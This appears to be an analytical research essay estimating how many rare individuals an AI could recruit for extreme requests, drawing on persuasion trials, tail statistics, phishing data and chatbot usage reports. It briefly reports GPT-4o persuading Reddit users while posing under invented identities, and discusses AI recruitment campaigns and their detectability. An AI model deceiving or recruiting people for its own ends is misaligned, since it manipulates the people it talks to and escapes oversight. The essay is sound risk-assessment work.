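Behaviour shows a similar pattern. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos published a comparison of nudge trials in academic journals with trials by two organisations that ran nudges at scale for American governments. Nudges are small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder. The average effect was several times smaller at scale, but they attributed most of the gap to selective publication, meaning that journals had mainly printed the trials with large effects. Selective publication should matter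 less for the largest AI persuasion experiments, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported weak results along with strong ones.

AI that only helps people write may also have no visible effect. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. The share of petitions that got at least one comment within 30 days was 2.5 percentage points lower after the tool's release, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers of those petitions did not talk to an AI, so this is evidence about AI-assisted appeals rather than AI conversations.

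People on Prolific may be easier to persuade than registered voters. Before launching their service, Velez and colleagues tested its two models on Prolific in openly persuasive conversations about basic income. One model moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and the other by 0.82. In the field experiment, the openly persuasive conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations. The gap is consistent with Prolific participants being easier to persuade, but the Prolific test was small and the two tests differed in more than their participants.

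These discounts are easy to apply twice. An advertisement's low field effect already includes the people who ignored it, so an estimate with a separate stage for engagement, like the funnel, should apply only the shrinkage that remains among people who actually talk. For example, multiplying a 12.8-point effect by a 1% engagement rate and then by the experts' 14% gives 0.018 percentage points, or about 180 signers per million people contacted. But the 14% is low partly because some viewers were not paying attention to a video, and for a chatbot the engagement rate already covers inattention. The right multiplier for people who have chosen to talk is unknown, and could be above 100% if they are mostly sympathisers.

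### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli finds almost no sign of AI's influence in the world, though its persuasiveness in experiments suggests that some should perhaps be visible by now. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have not done better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Tadepalli attributes the gap between studies and practice mainly to the fact that study participants have agreed to pay attention.

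The election results are weak evidence about conversations. Viewers can't ask an AI-generated video questions, and even very persuasive text conversations would not have shown up in the totals. Suppose each of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, which had an effect of 21 percentage points. That would gain 2,100 votes among the 1.1 million people contacted, or 0.19 percentage points. A polling error of four points would hide an effect twenty times that size. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

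The missing effects do support the narrower claim that few people enter such conversations. Simon (2026) also takes this view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. But Linch thinks experiments may also understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules stop researchers from letting them lie freely.

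The main example is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments of the kind posted there, and those by its model GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o post on the forum without telling users, and it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. It posted under invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

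The two percentiles are not directly comparable. The contractors judged how persuasive the arguments seemed, and Chen and colleagues point out that such judgements rarely predict whether a message works. The forum's users had asked to have their views challenged, so the AI did not have to win their attention. The example supports Linch's claim about acceptance, since deception may make an AI more persuasive than an experiment without deception can show. It doesn't contradict what Tadepalli and Simon say about how hard it is to start the conversation.

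### Do missing mass effects matter for rare recruits?

Election results, polls and measures of online reach track changes in large groups. Ten recruits in a million people would be too few to show up in them, or in the average effect in an experiment. So the absence of mass persuasion is almost no evidence about how many people would agree to an extreme request.

The low engagement rate would limit recruitment too, because an AI can't recruit more people than it talks to. If 1% of a million contacts lead to a conversation, there can be at most 10,000 recruits, however persuasive the AI is. For most threat models, that limit is too high to be reassuring. At Chen and colleagues' price of $3.68 per conversation, 10,000 conversations would cost less than $40,000, so an operator with money could make up for a low rate by contacting more people.

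A low engagement rate also makes a large campaign much easier to detect, which may matter more than the added expense. At a rate of 1%, the operator has to contact about a hundred people for each conversation, and any of them could report the approach. If one in 10,000 did, the operator would face about one report for every hundred conversations, compared with one for every 10,000 if everyone contacted were willing to talk.

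A plan that depends on particular people is even more sensitive to the share who enter a conversation. A campaign that needs any hundred volunteers can replace people who ignore it, but one that needs an employee with access to a certain system has only a few people to try. If there were five such employees, each with an independent 1% chance of entering a conversation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5%. The 1% comes from mass political messages, though, and employees might respond very differently to a message about their own work.

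## Why can an average effect mislead about rare recruits?

Estimating how many people an AI could recruit requires knowing what share of the people who start a conversation with it will do what it asks. When only a few people in a million would agree, experiments are too small to measure that share, so researchers usually use the average effect on an outcome that is easier to measure. But the number of rare recruits can vary widely for the same average effect.

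### Only one outcome per person

In the earlier case, 33% of people sign something after a conversation and 20% sign without one. The average effect of 13 percentage points is the share of people the conversation moved to sign minus the share it put off signing, so more than 13% may have been moved to sign. The experiment can't measure the two shares separately, because each person is in only one group and we never see what they would have done in the other.

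*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an online test in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and lost the other half. More data of the same kind would never show which of these happened.

The two shares do set limits on how many people the conversation moved:

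smallest possible share = treated share − control share = 33% − 20% = 13%

largest possible share = the smaller of the treated share and (1 − control share) = the smaller of 33% and 80% = 33%

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The conversation won over 13% of people if it put nobody off, and 33% if it put off all 20 people in every hundred who would have signed anyway, because every signature then came from somebody who would not have. Dividing these limits by the 80% who would not have signed without the conversation gives a persuasion rate between 16.25% and 41.25%. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that any value in this range fits the shares who signed with and without the conversation. They warn that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance.

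The top of the range is probably far too high. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that populations reach such bounds only under extreme conditions. Here, that would require everyone who was about to sign to refuse because an AI had asked.

Knowing more about the participants narrows the range, as Kallus also shows. Suppose a fifth of the population are habitual signers, of whom 90% sign without the conversation and 95% with it. Among everybody else, 2.5% sign without it and 17.5% with it. The totals are still 20% and 33%, but calculating the limits for each group as a share of the whole population and adding them gives a range of only 13% to 16%. The range is narrow because few habitual signers remained to persuade and few other people would have signed anyway.

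Similar limits exist for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as income. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2023) applied them to a microfinance programme and found that they can be informative even when the average effects are not statistically significant. So an average effect near zero is poor evidence that a conversation affected nobody.

This particular problem largely disappears for extreme requests. If nobody would act unprompted, the conversation can't dissuade anyone, so the share of people who act afterwards is the share it persuaded. But researchers have to infer that share from how people respond to easier requests.

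### A bar that few people clear

A threshold model is one way to make that inference. Each person has some willingness to carry out a request and acts if that willingness is above a threshold, which is higher for more demanding requests. Geneticists use the same model for disease. In *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits*, for example, people's liability to a disease follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the prevalence of the disease is the share of people above a fixed threshold.

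Suppose the bar is 4 standard deviations above the average willingness, and a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and under a normal curve about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Velez and colleagues found that an openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on opinion. I use that figure as a stand-in because nobody has measured the equivalent effect on willingness to do something extreme.

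Under a normal curve, about 32 people in a million are above the bar before the conversation and 136 after it, a gain of about 105. The result is very different if willingness has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. A standard example, the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, puts about 3,080 people in a million above the bar before the conversation and 4,030 after it, a gain of about 950.

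The conversation multiplies the number of people above the bar by 4.3 under the normal curve and by only 1.3 under the heavy-tailed one, yet it adds about nine times as many recruits in the heavy-tailed population. A normal curve falls off increasingly fast, so a small shift greatly changes the share of people above a high bar, but hardly anyone is near that bar. In the t distribution, the share above a high bar is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of the bar's height, so the same shift multiplies that share by only about (4/3.64)³, or 1.33.

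The gap between the two curves depends on how demanding the request is. The table gives the number of people per million above the bar before and after the same shift of 0.36 standard deviations.

| Height of the bar, in standard deviations | Normal curve | Gain | Heavy-tailed curve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 → 4,145 | 2,795 | 6,920 → 9,810 | 2,890 |
| 4 | 32 → 136 | 105 | 3,080 → 4,030 | 950 |
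| 5 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 1.5 | 1,620 → 2,010 | 390 |

The two curves give similar numbers of added recruits at 3 standard deviations, but at 5 the heavy-tailed curve gives more than 250 times as many as the other.

The shape of the curve also affects how much persuasion matters. If none of these people would act until somebody asked, a recruiter gains everyone above the bar, including those who were above it from the start. With the bar at 4, more than three-quarters of the 4,030 recruits in the heavy-tailed population were already above it, so an AI with no persuasive skill would still recruit them just by asking. In the normal population, it would recruit less than a quarter of the 136.

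Results for an easy request can't show which curve is right. Signing rates of 20% and 33% fit a normal curve if the conversation raised willingness by 0.40 standard deviations, and fit the t distribution equally well if it raised willingness by 0.28. But for a request with the bar at 4, the normal curve predicts about 130 added recruits per million and the t distribution about 720.

### Does everyone move by the same amount?

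These figures all assume that the conversation moves everyone equally. If it does, every added recruit was already nearly willing, within 0.36 standard deviations of the bar. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* raises the same possibility in trials of Alzheimer's drugs, where a trivial effect can increase the number of "responders" by moving borderline patients past the cut-off.

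Medicine offers some support for assuming that a treatment affects everyone equally. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of randomised trials, found that in most trials treatment barely changed, or even reduced, the variation in patients' outcomes. If a treatment helped some people greatly and others not at all, outcomes would usually vary more in the treated group than in the control group. The review concludes that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption for most of these trials.

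However, a comparison of spread can easily miss a few people who respond very strongly. Suppose a conversation raises the willingness of one person in a thousand by 4 standard deviations and has no effect on anybody else. If willingness follows a normal curve, about half of those people end up above a bar at 4 standard deviations. That makes 500 recruits per million, almost five times as many as the equal shift produced. Average willingness rises by just 0.004 standard deviations, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises by 1.6%. Neither rise would be noticeable in an experiment with a thousand people in each group, where chance alone typically makes the two variances differ by about 6%.

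Persuasion experiments give ambiguous evidence about whether persuasion shifts everyone equally. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. An equal shift in willingness would produce this pattern if supporters started closer to the bar for signing. Raising willingness by 0.36 standard deviations adds about 10 signers per hundred in a group whose average is 1 standard deviation below the bar, but only 0.3 per hundred in a group 3 standard deviations below it. The stronger evidence against an equal shift is that opinions moved mostly among people who were not supporters. If one quantity governed both opinions and signatures, shifting it equally for everyone would not move opinions mostly in that group.

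### Agreeing three times and asking ten times

Experiments that make one request of each person also can't show whether some people would always agree and others never would, or whether everyone would agree some of the time. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines a trial in which 1,000 patients each take a drug once and it works for 700 of them. The drug may always work for 70% of patients and never for the others, or it may work for every patient 70% of the time. Senn says most clinical trials can't distinguish between these possibilities, although people often assume without evidence that some patients are responders and others are not.

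The same ambiguity matters a lot for recruitment. Take two populations in which 1% of people, on average, agree to a request. In the even population, everybody has a 1% chance of agreeing each time they're asked. In the uneven population, 1% of people have a 70% chance and everybody else has a chance of about 0.3%. Assume that a person's answer to one request doesn't affect their answer to the next, though in real campaigns it often would.

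| What the campaign needs from each person | Recruits per million, even population | Recruits per million, uneven population |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to a single request | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agreement to three requests in a row | 1 | 3,430 |
| At least one agreement in ten tries | 95,600 | 39,600 |

An experiment with a single request gives the same result in both populations, however many people take part. But the uneven population has over 3,000 times as many people who agree three times in a row, because the same people keep agreeing. The even population has 1,000,000 × 0.01³, or 1. The uneven one has 10,000 × 0.7³, or 3,430, and everybody else adds practically nothing. Demanding tasks often have several steps at which a person can refuse, so the table's row for three requests may be closer to the recruitment that worries threat modellers than the row for a single request.

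Concentrated susceptibility helps with demanding tasks, but it is a disadvantage when a campaign needs only one yes from each person and can keep asking. After three tries, 97% of the susceptible people in the uneven population have agreed at least once. The other seven tries go almost entirely to people with a 0.3% chance of agreeing, whereas every try in the even population reaches people with a 1% chance.

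Both results follow from the shapes of two formulas. If *p* is a person's chance of agreeing each time, the chance of agreeing three times is *p*³, which rises more steeply as *p* increases. Variation in *p* between people therefore raises the average of *p*³ if the average *p* stays the same, because people with a high *p* raise it more than people with a low *p* lower it. The chance of at least one agreement in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which levels off as *p* increases, so the same variation lowers its average. This rule is called Jensen's inequality.

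Repeated attempts help less when the chance of success varies from case to case. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from small language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, like the chance of tossing only tails. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, because attempts kept failing on a small share of very hard problems. In one case the paper works through, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and ten attempts all fail on 1/11, or about 9%, of problems. If every problem had a 50% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail on only 0.1%.

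Averages in health data can also obscure large differences between people. *Unobserved individual-level variation in cardiovascular mortality in birth cohorts* estimated that about 20% of people account for about 80% of the risk of dying early from cardiovascular disease. Whether susceptibility to an AI's requests is as concentrated would have to be measured separately.

### What a trial without recruits can rule out

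If researchers made a risky request to 1,500 people and nobody agreed, the risk might still not be negligible. If the true rate of agreement were *p*, the chance of seeing no agreement would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.2%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as 2,000 recruits per million.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, gives the shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. When none of *n* people has an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers must consider how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for the event. A recruitment trial that ended on the day of the conversation would miss anyone who acted a week later.

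Drug testing has the same limitation. *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, generally recommends giving a drug to 1,500 people before approval if it is for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. According to the guidance, some risks can be expected to appear only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of patients use the drug.

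| People who receive the request, with no recruits | Highest rate still plausible, per million |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

The petition experiments were among the largest of their kind, with about 15,000 participants. A trial would need about 300,000 people to rule out 10 recruits per million, which is nearly three times the number of active Prolific users in the United States. It would cost about $717,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific. Even then, the result would apply only to one request, made by one model to people who were paid to take part.

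Such a trial would also be unethical if the request were truly dangerous. Counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics would be much easier to do on a large scale, but Akbulut and colleagues found that this frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Reading transcripts therefore can't replace measuring what people do.

### Better designs

Making a second request to the same people is a far better way to tell an even population from an uneven one than making one request to more people. Among 1,500 participants, about 15 would agree to the first request in either population. If the researchers then made a comparable request, about 7 of those 15 would agree again in the uneven population, and probably none in the even one. A small experiment with a harmless request could detect this difference.

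Senn recommends a similar approach for drugs, in which each patient switches between treatments several times, but notes that the pharmaceutical industry has rarely if ever run such trials. The method is harder to apply to persuasion because people remember what they agreed to last time, whereas a drug can wear off before the next round. If someone agrees twice, the first agreement may be part of the reason for the second.

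Researchers could also make a series of harmless requests, each more demanding than the last, to see how quickly agreement falls. In the threshold example, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 standard deviations cuts the number of people above it after the conversation by a factor of about 30 under the normal curve, but only 2.4 under the heavy-tailed one. But nobody knows how far apart two real requests are on the scale of willingness, so a sharp fall could mean a thin tail or just a much more demanding request.

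A trial would need fewer participants if it concentrated on the people most likely to agree. If every possible recruit were in 1% of the population, and a trial of 3,000 people from that group produced no recruits, the upper limit on the recruitment rate would be 0.1% in the group, or 10 per million in the whole population. Reaching the same limit by sampling the whole population would take 300,000 people. The smaller trial works only if the other 99% contains no possible recruits, which it would not test.

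Reports of real incidents after a model's release could show that rare recruits exist, but they would be a poor basis for calculating a rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Incidents involving AI would also be underreported, since people who helped an AI do something illegal would have good reason not to report it.

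### Is extrapolating a tail guesswork?

Apart from the very large trial, these designs all use fairly common behaviour to infer something much rarer. A reasonable objection is that the answer then comes from the assumed curve, not the data. Specialists in rare events largely share this worry. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) says that extrapolating beyond the observed data "requires an act of faith" that mathematical regularities continue there, and that uncertainty can increase sharply further into the tail. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) illustrates the problem with a sample of 200 values, none of which fall in the range of interest.

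Relying on the sample alone instead of a formula is no safer. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) finds that this approach fails for heavy-tailed quantities even with a moderately large sample, because the main uncertainty is about the part of the tail missing from the sample.

The best evidence that such forecasts can work comes from research on AI models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict dangerous outputs too rare to appear in a test. They measured each query's probability of producing such an output, even when it was tiny. They then took the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fitted a straight line to how quickly queries became rarer as a transformed version of the probability increased. They extended this line to make their forecast.

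This method's forecasts of the frequency of queries that routinely bring out dangerous information were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries in the test, most of which were ordinary, were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. The objection therefore holds for extrapolating from the centre of a distribution, but much less for extrapolating from the highest values in a sample.

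Jones and colleagues could read a query's probability directly from the model, or put the same query to it hundreds of times with no memory of earlier answers. But a person gives one yes or no answer and can't be reset and asked again, so experiments on people don't supply the individual probabilities that the method extrapolates from. The researchers also drew their test queries and the queries they forecast from the same source, whereas a campaign would reach people very different from paid participants.

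For people, a range is a more realistic aim. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses several models of the tail at once because the right one is usually unknown and a poor choice can produce severe errors. In the threshold example, the two curves give a range of 105 to 950 added recruits per million with the bar at 4, which is wide but usable. With the bar at 5, the range is 1.5 to 390, which is mainly useful for showing that neither end should be treated as established.

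Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release will act on some estimate of how common recruits are, even if they decline to extrapolate. Treating a trial with no recruits among 1,500 people as proof that there would be none in a million is also a guess.

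## How unevenly is susceptibility spread across people?

A person's susceptibility is the probability that they will agree to a given request from a given source. Nobody appears to have measured how it varies between people for the extreme requests in threat models. The available evidence comes from political advertising, arguments about conspiracy theories, phishing tests and records of ordinary chatbot use. People differ in lasting ways in the common behaviours researchers can measure, but most of the differences are moderate.

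### Similar averages across groups

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides the strongest evidence against large differences between people. It reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in closely contested states and elsewhere.

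Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences between advertisements. People could still vary a lot in how they respond to the same advertisement.

AI conversations also seem to work across many kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics of the study's participants. Only participants' initial opinion and knowledge of the issue made a detectable difference.

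But similar group averages are weak evidence about rare individuals. Suppose an advertisement would move 1 in 1,000 Republicans and 2 in 1,000 Democrats from one end of the scale to the other, and affect nobody else. Highly susceptible people would be twice as common among Democrats, but the average effects in the two parties would differ by only 0.1% of the scale's range. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in Coppock and colleagues' comparison of the parties was about 0.9% of the range, nine times that difference. If highly susceptible people were equally common in both parties, the averages would match whether such people were rare or common.

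Party may also be the wrong characteristic to compare. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how much a participant's belief after the conversation would differ depending on which side the AI argued. The estimated difference was 17.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Trust in AI reliably predicted who moved further, but political identification, age, race and religiosity did not.

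### Equal averages and unequal extremes

The first experiment by Costello and colleagues shows how much an average can leave out. Each of 1,092 people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

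However, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to largely abandon one. If only people who moved by at least 40 points went on to act, a million conversations arguing against the theory would produce 160,000 recruits and a million arguing for it would produce 70,000, even though the average changes were similar.

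The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in a later experiment with four newer models. The pattern may be partly because beliefs started at an average of 55, which left more room to fall than to rise.

Even so, the tail is not heavy. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published confidence intervals imply that changes in belief had a standard deviation of roughly 17 points when the AI argued for a theory and 24 when it argued against one. Normal curves with those standard deviations would put about 6% and 12% of people beyond 40 points, not far below the actual 7% and 16%. The belief scale stops at 100, so it couldn't show much of a tail anyway.

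People also did not always act on a changed belief. In the later experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they were to share it. Three of the models raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in support of a theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the three.

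### Employees who click again

Phishing tests are closer to recruitment, because they measure an action and repeat the request. A phishing email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send harmless imitations to see who falls for them. In *Phishing for Long Tails*, Canham, Posey and colleagues (2021) studied employees who click repeatedly and "protective stewards", who never click and tend to report the emails. The podcast Cyber Ways, which interviewed two of the researchers, says in its summary that they found a minority of users made most of the clicks.

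Chance alone can produce what looks like a heavy tail of susceptible people. Fortra's *How to successfully manage repeat clickers*, a security company's guide, cites an analysis in which about 6% of 6,000 employees accounted for nearly 29% of failures on phishing tests. If every employee had the same 5% chance of failing each of eight tests, about 6% would fail at least twice, and they would account for 30% of all failures. A concentration like this is evidence of unequal susceptibility only if it exceeds what equal chances would produce, which depends on how many emails each person received.

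*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) provides enough detail to make the comparison. Over 15 months, a company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees, who clicked on 5.7% of them. The company added a warning to the emails for two-thirds of the employees, which greatly reduced clicking. The table compares the results with those expected if everyone who saw the same kind of warning were equally likely to click.

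| | Actual result | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who clicked at least once | 4,729 | 5,222 |
| Employees who clicked at least twice | 1,448 | 1,218 |
| Share of all clicks made by those who clicked at least twice | 51% | 40% |

There were 230 more repeat clickers than expected if all employees had been equally likely to click, an excess of only 19%. But that excess is about seven standard deviations, so the employees did differ in susceptibility. A tenth of the employees made half of the clicks, though most of that concentration would have occurred even if they had all been equally susceptible. One employee fell for six of the eight emails, which would rarely happen by chance even in a company this large, but one person is too little evidence for estimating how common highly susceptible people are.

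The company also showed half of the employees a training page whenever they fell for an email. More employees in that half clicked at least twice (801, compared with 647 in the other half), so the training may have caused some of the repeat clicking. But it doesn't explain all of the excess, because employees who never saw the page also included about a fifth more repeat clickers than expected.

### Is it the person or the previous click?

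People might click on test emails repeatedly because they have a lasting susceptibility, or because one click makes the next more likely. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using data on 19,341 university employees and 17 test emails sent over nearly four years. Employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

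After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lasting differences explain 85 to 90% of the apparent effect of the earlier click at the low end of this range, but only about 40% at the high end.

These data are also a real example of the two-request test, which distinguishes an even population from an uneven one. In the hypothetical uneven population, where 1% of people had a 70% chance of agreeing, those who agreed once would agree again about half the time, or 49 times as often as the average person. The university employees who clicked once were only 1.6 times as likely as average to click on the next email. Even if lasting differences between people explained all of that increase, individual chances of clicking would have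 a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around an average of 12%. That is a lot of variation, but there is no sign of a small group that nearly always complies.

Clicking is so common that the ratio could not exceed about eight, which limits the comparison. Rarer behaviour may divide people more sharply. Only 5.6% of the university's test emails led to a report, but employees who reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Habitual reporters could make a recruitment campaign easier to detect.

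Susceptibility also depended on the message. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 11 percentage points when the two emails used the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by about 4 points when they had none in common. Somebody who falls for fake parcel notices may therefore be no more likely than average to help an AI. Clicking on a phishing link is also usually a careless mistake, whereas most recruits would have to carry out a task deliberately, even if the AI had lied about the task's purpose.

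Repeat victims of fraud seem a closer parallel, since they hand over money more than once, but their numbers are harder to interpret than the results of a phishing test. Everyone in a phishing test receives the same number of emails, whereas criminals may approach previous victims more often. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of falling for any one approach, but 1% of people receive 50 approaches and everyone else receives one. Among a million people, about 900 would become repeat victims, all of them in the heavily targeted group, even though everyone is equally susceptible. Fraud records can be evidence of a heavy tail only if they also show how often criminals approached each person.

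### Susceptibility questionnaires

Psychologists have also tried to measure susceptibility by asking people about themselves. The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II) has ten parts, covering topics such as how much people enjoy effortful thinking, how far they plan ahead and how they feel about advertising.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants completed the scale after an AI argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Within single experiments, the scores predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. Across all three, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of adopting the AI's answer, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.1. The link came mainly from people who disliked effortful thinking. Because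 participants completed the scale after the conversations, the conversations might have influenced their answers to it.

The AI's record affected whether people adopted its answer much more than their questionnaire scores did. When participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the AI's last answer if its earlier advice had all been right, and 61% did if it had all been wrong. The questionnaire result implies a gap of about 16 percentage points between people two standard deviations above the average score and people two below.

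A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but no measure could come close to 1 here, because a single yes or no depends heavily on chance. Among the university employees, even a perfect measure of each person's chance of clicking would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with whether they clicked on a particular email. A questionnaire might therefore measure susceptibility better than its predictions of single outcomes suggest. To test this, researchers would have to make several requests of each person who filled it in. They would also need far more participants to learn whether very high scores identify the rare people who would agree to something extreme.

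### Rare reactions to chatbots

Chatbot companies can observe far more people than any experiment can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of rare conversation. The table converts these estimates to counts, using the figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

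| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detection system may flag more healthy people than ill ones. A system that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce the entire figure of 560,000 even if no user had psychosis or mania.

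Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with a research group called ACS, used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. One person may have had many of these conversations, so multiplying the rates by a number of users would not give the number of people involved.

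The two companies measured emotional attachment and distress, not how many users would do something on an AI's behalf. Suppose 1.2 million people really are unusually attached to ChatGPT. If 1% of them would agree to a particular request, there would be 12,000 recruits, but if 0.01% would, there would be 120. The published figures don't help choose between these rates. People in a crisis may also be less able than most to complete a demanding task.

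Some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues describe comes closer to recruitment. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, or sent messages it had written for them and later regretted sending them. These cases show that some people give an AI a great deal of authority over their actions. But the messages served the users' own purposes, such as romance, so they don't show how many people would make a sacrifice for the AI's purposes.

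The rates also don't show that chatbots caused any of these reactions, because there is no control group of similar people who don't use them. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will always have some who are ill. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or distressed. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that users had given feedback on and found that potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they say they can't attribute the rise to any particular model from these data.

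### Lasting traits and passing states

A weekly rate doesn't show whether the same people have these signs every week. If they do, 1.2 million people would show heightened attachment to ChatGPT over a year. If different people did each week, the total would be about 62 million. A count of susceptible people likewise depends on whether susceptibility is a stable trait, such as a dislike of effortful thinking, or a passing state, such as debt, grief or isolation.

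In the uneven population, the highly susceptible 1% could always be the same people, or high susceptibility could last a month at a time and affect different people each month.

| Number of people per million | Stable trait | State that lasts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Highly susceptible at any moment | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Highly susceptible at some point in a year | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Would agree to three requests on the same day | 3,430 | 3,430 |
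| Would agree to three requests several months apart | 3,430 | About 1 |

A one-day experiment gives the same result whether susceptibility is a lasting trait or a temporary state. If it is a trait, a campaign soon runs out of highly susceptible people, but those it recruits are likely to keep helping. If it is a state, a long campaign keeps finding new people but is likely to lose them as their circumstances improve. States are therefore the greater concern when each recruit has to act only once, and traits are the greater concern when recruits have to help loyally for months.

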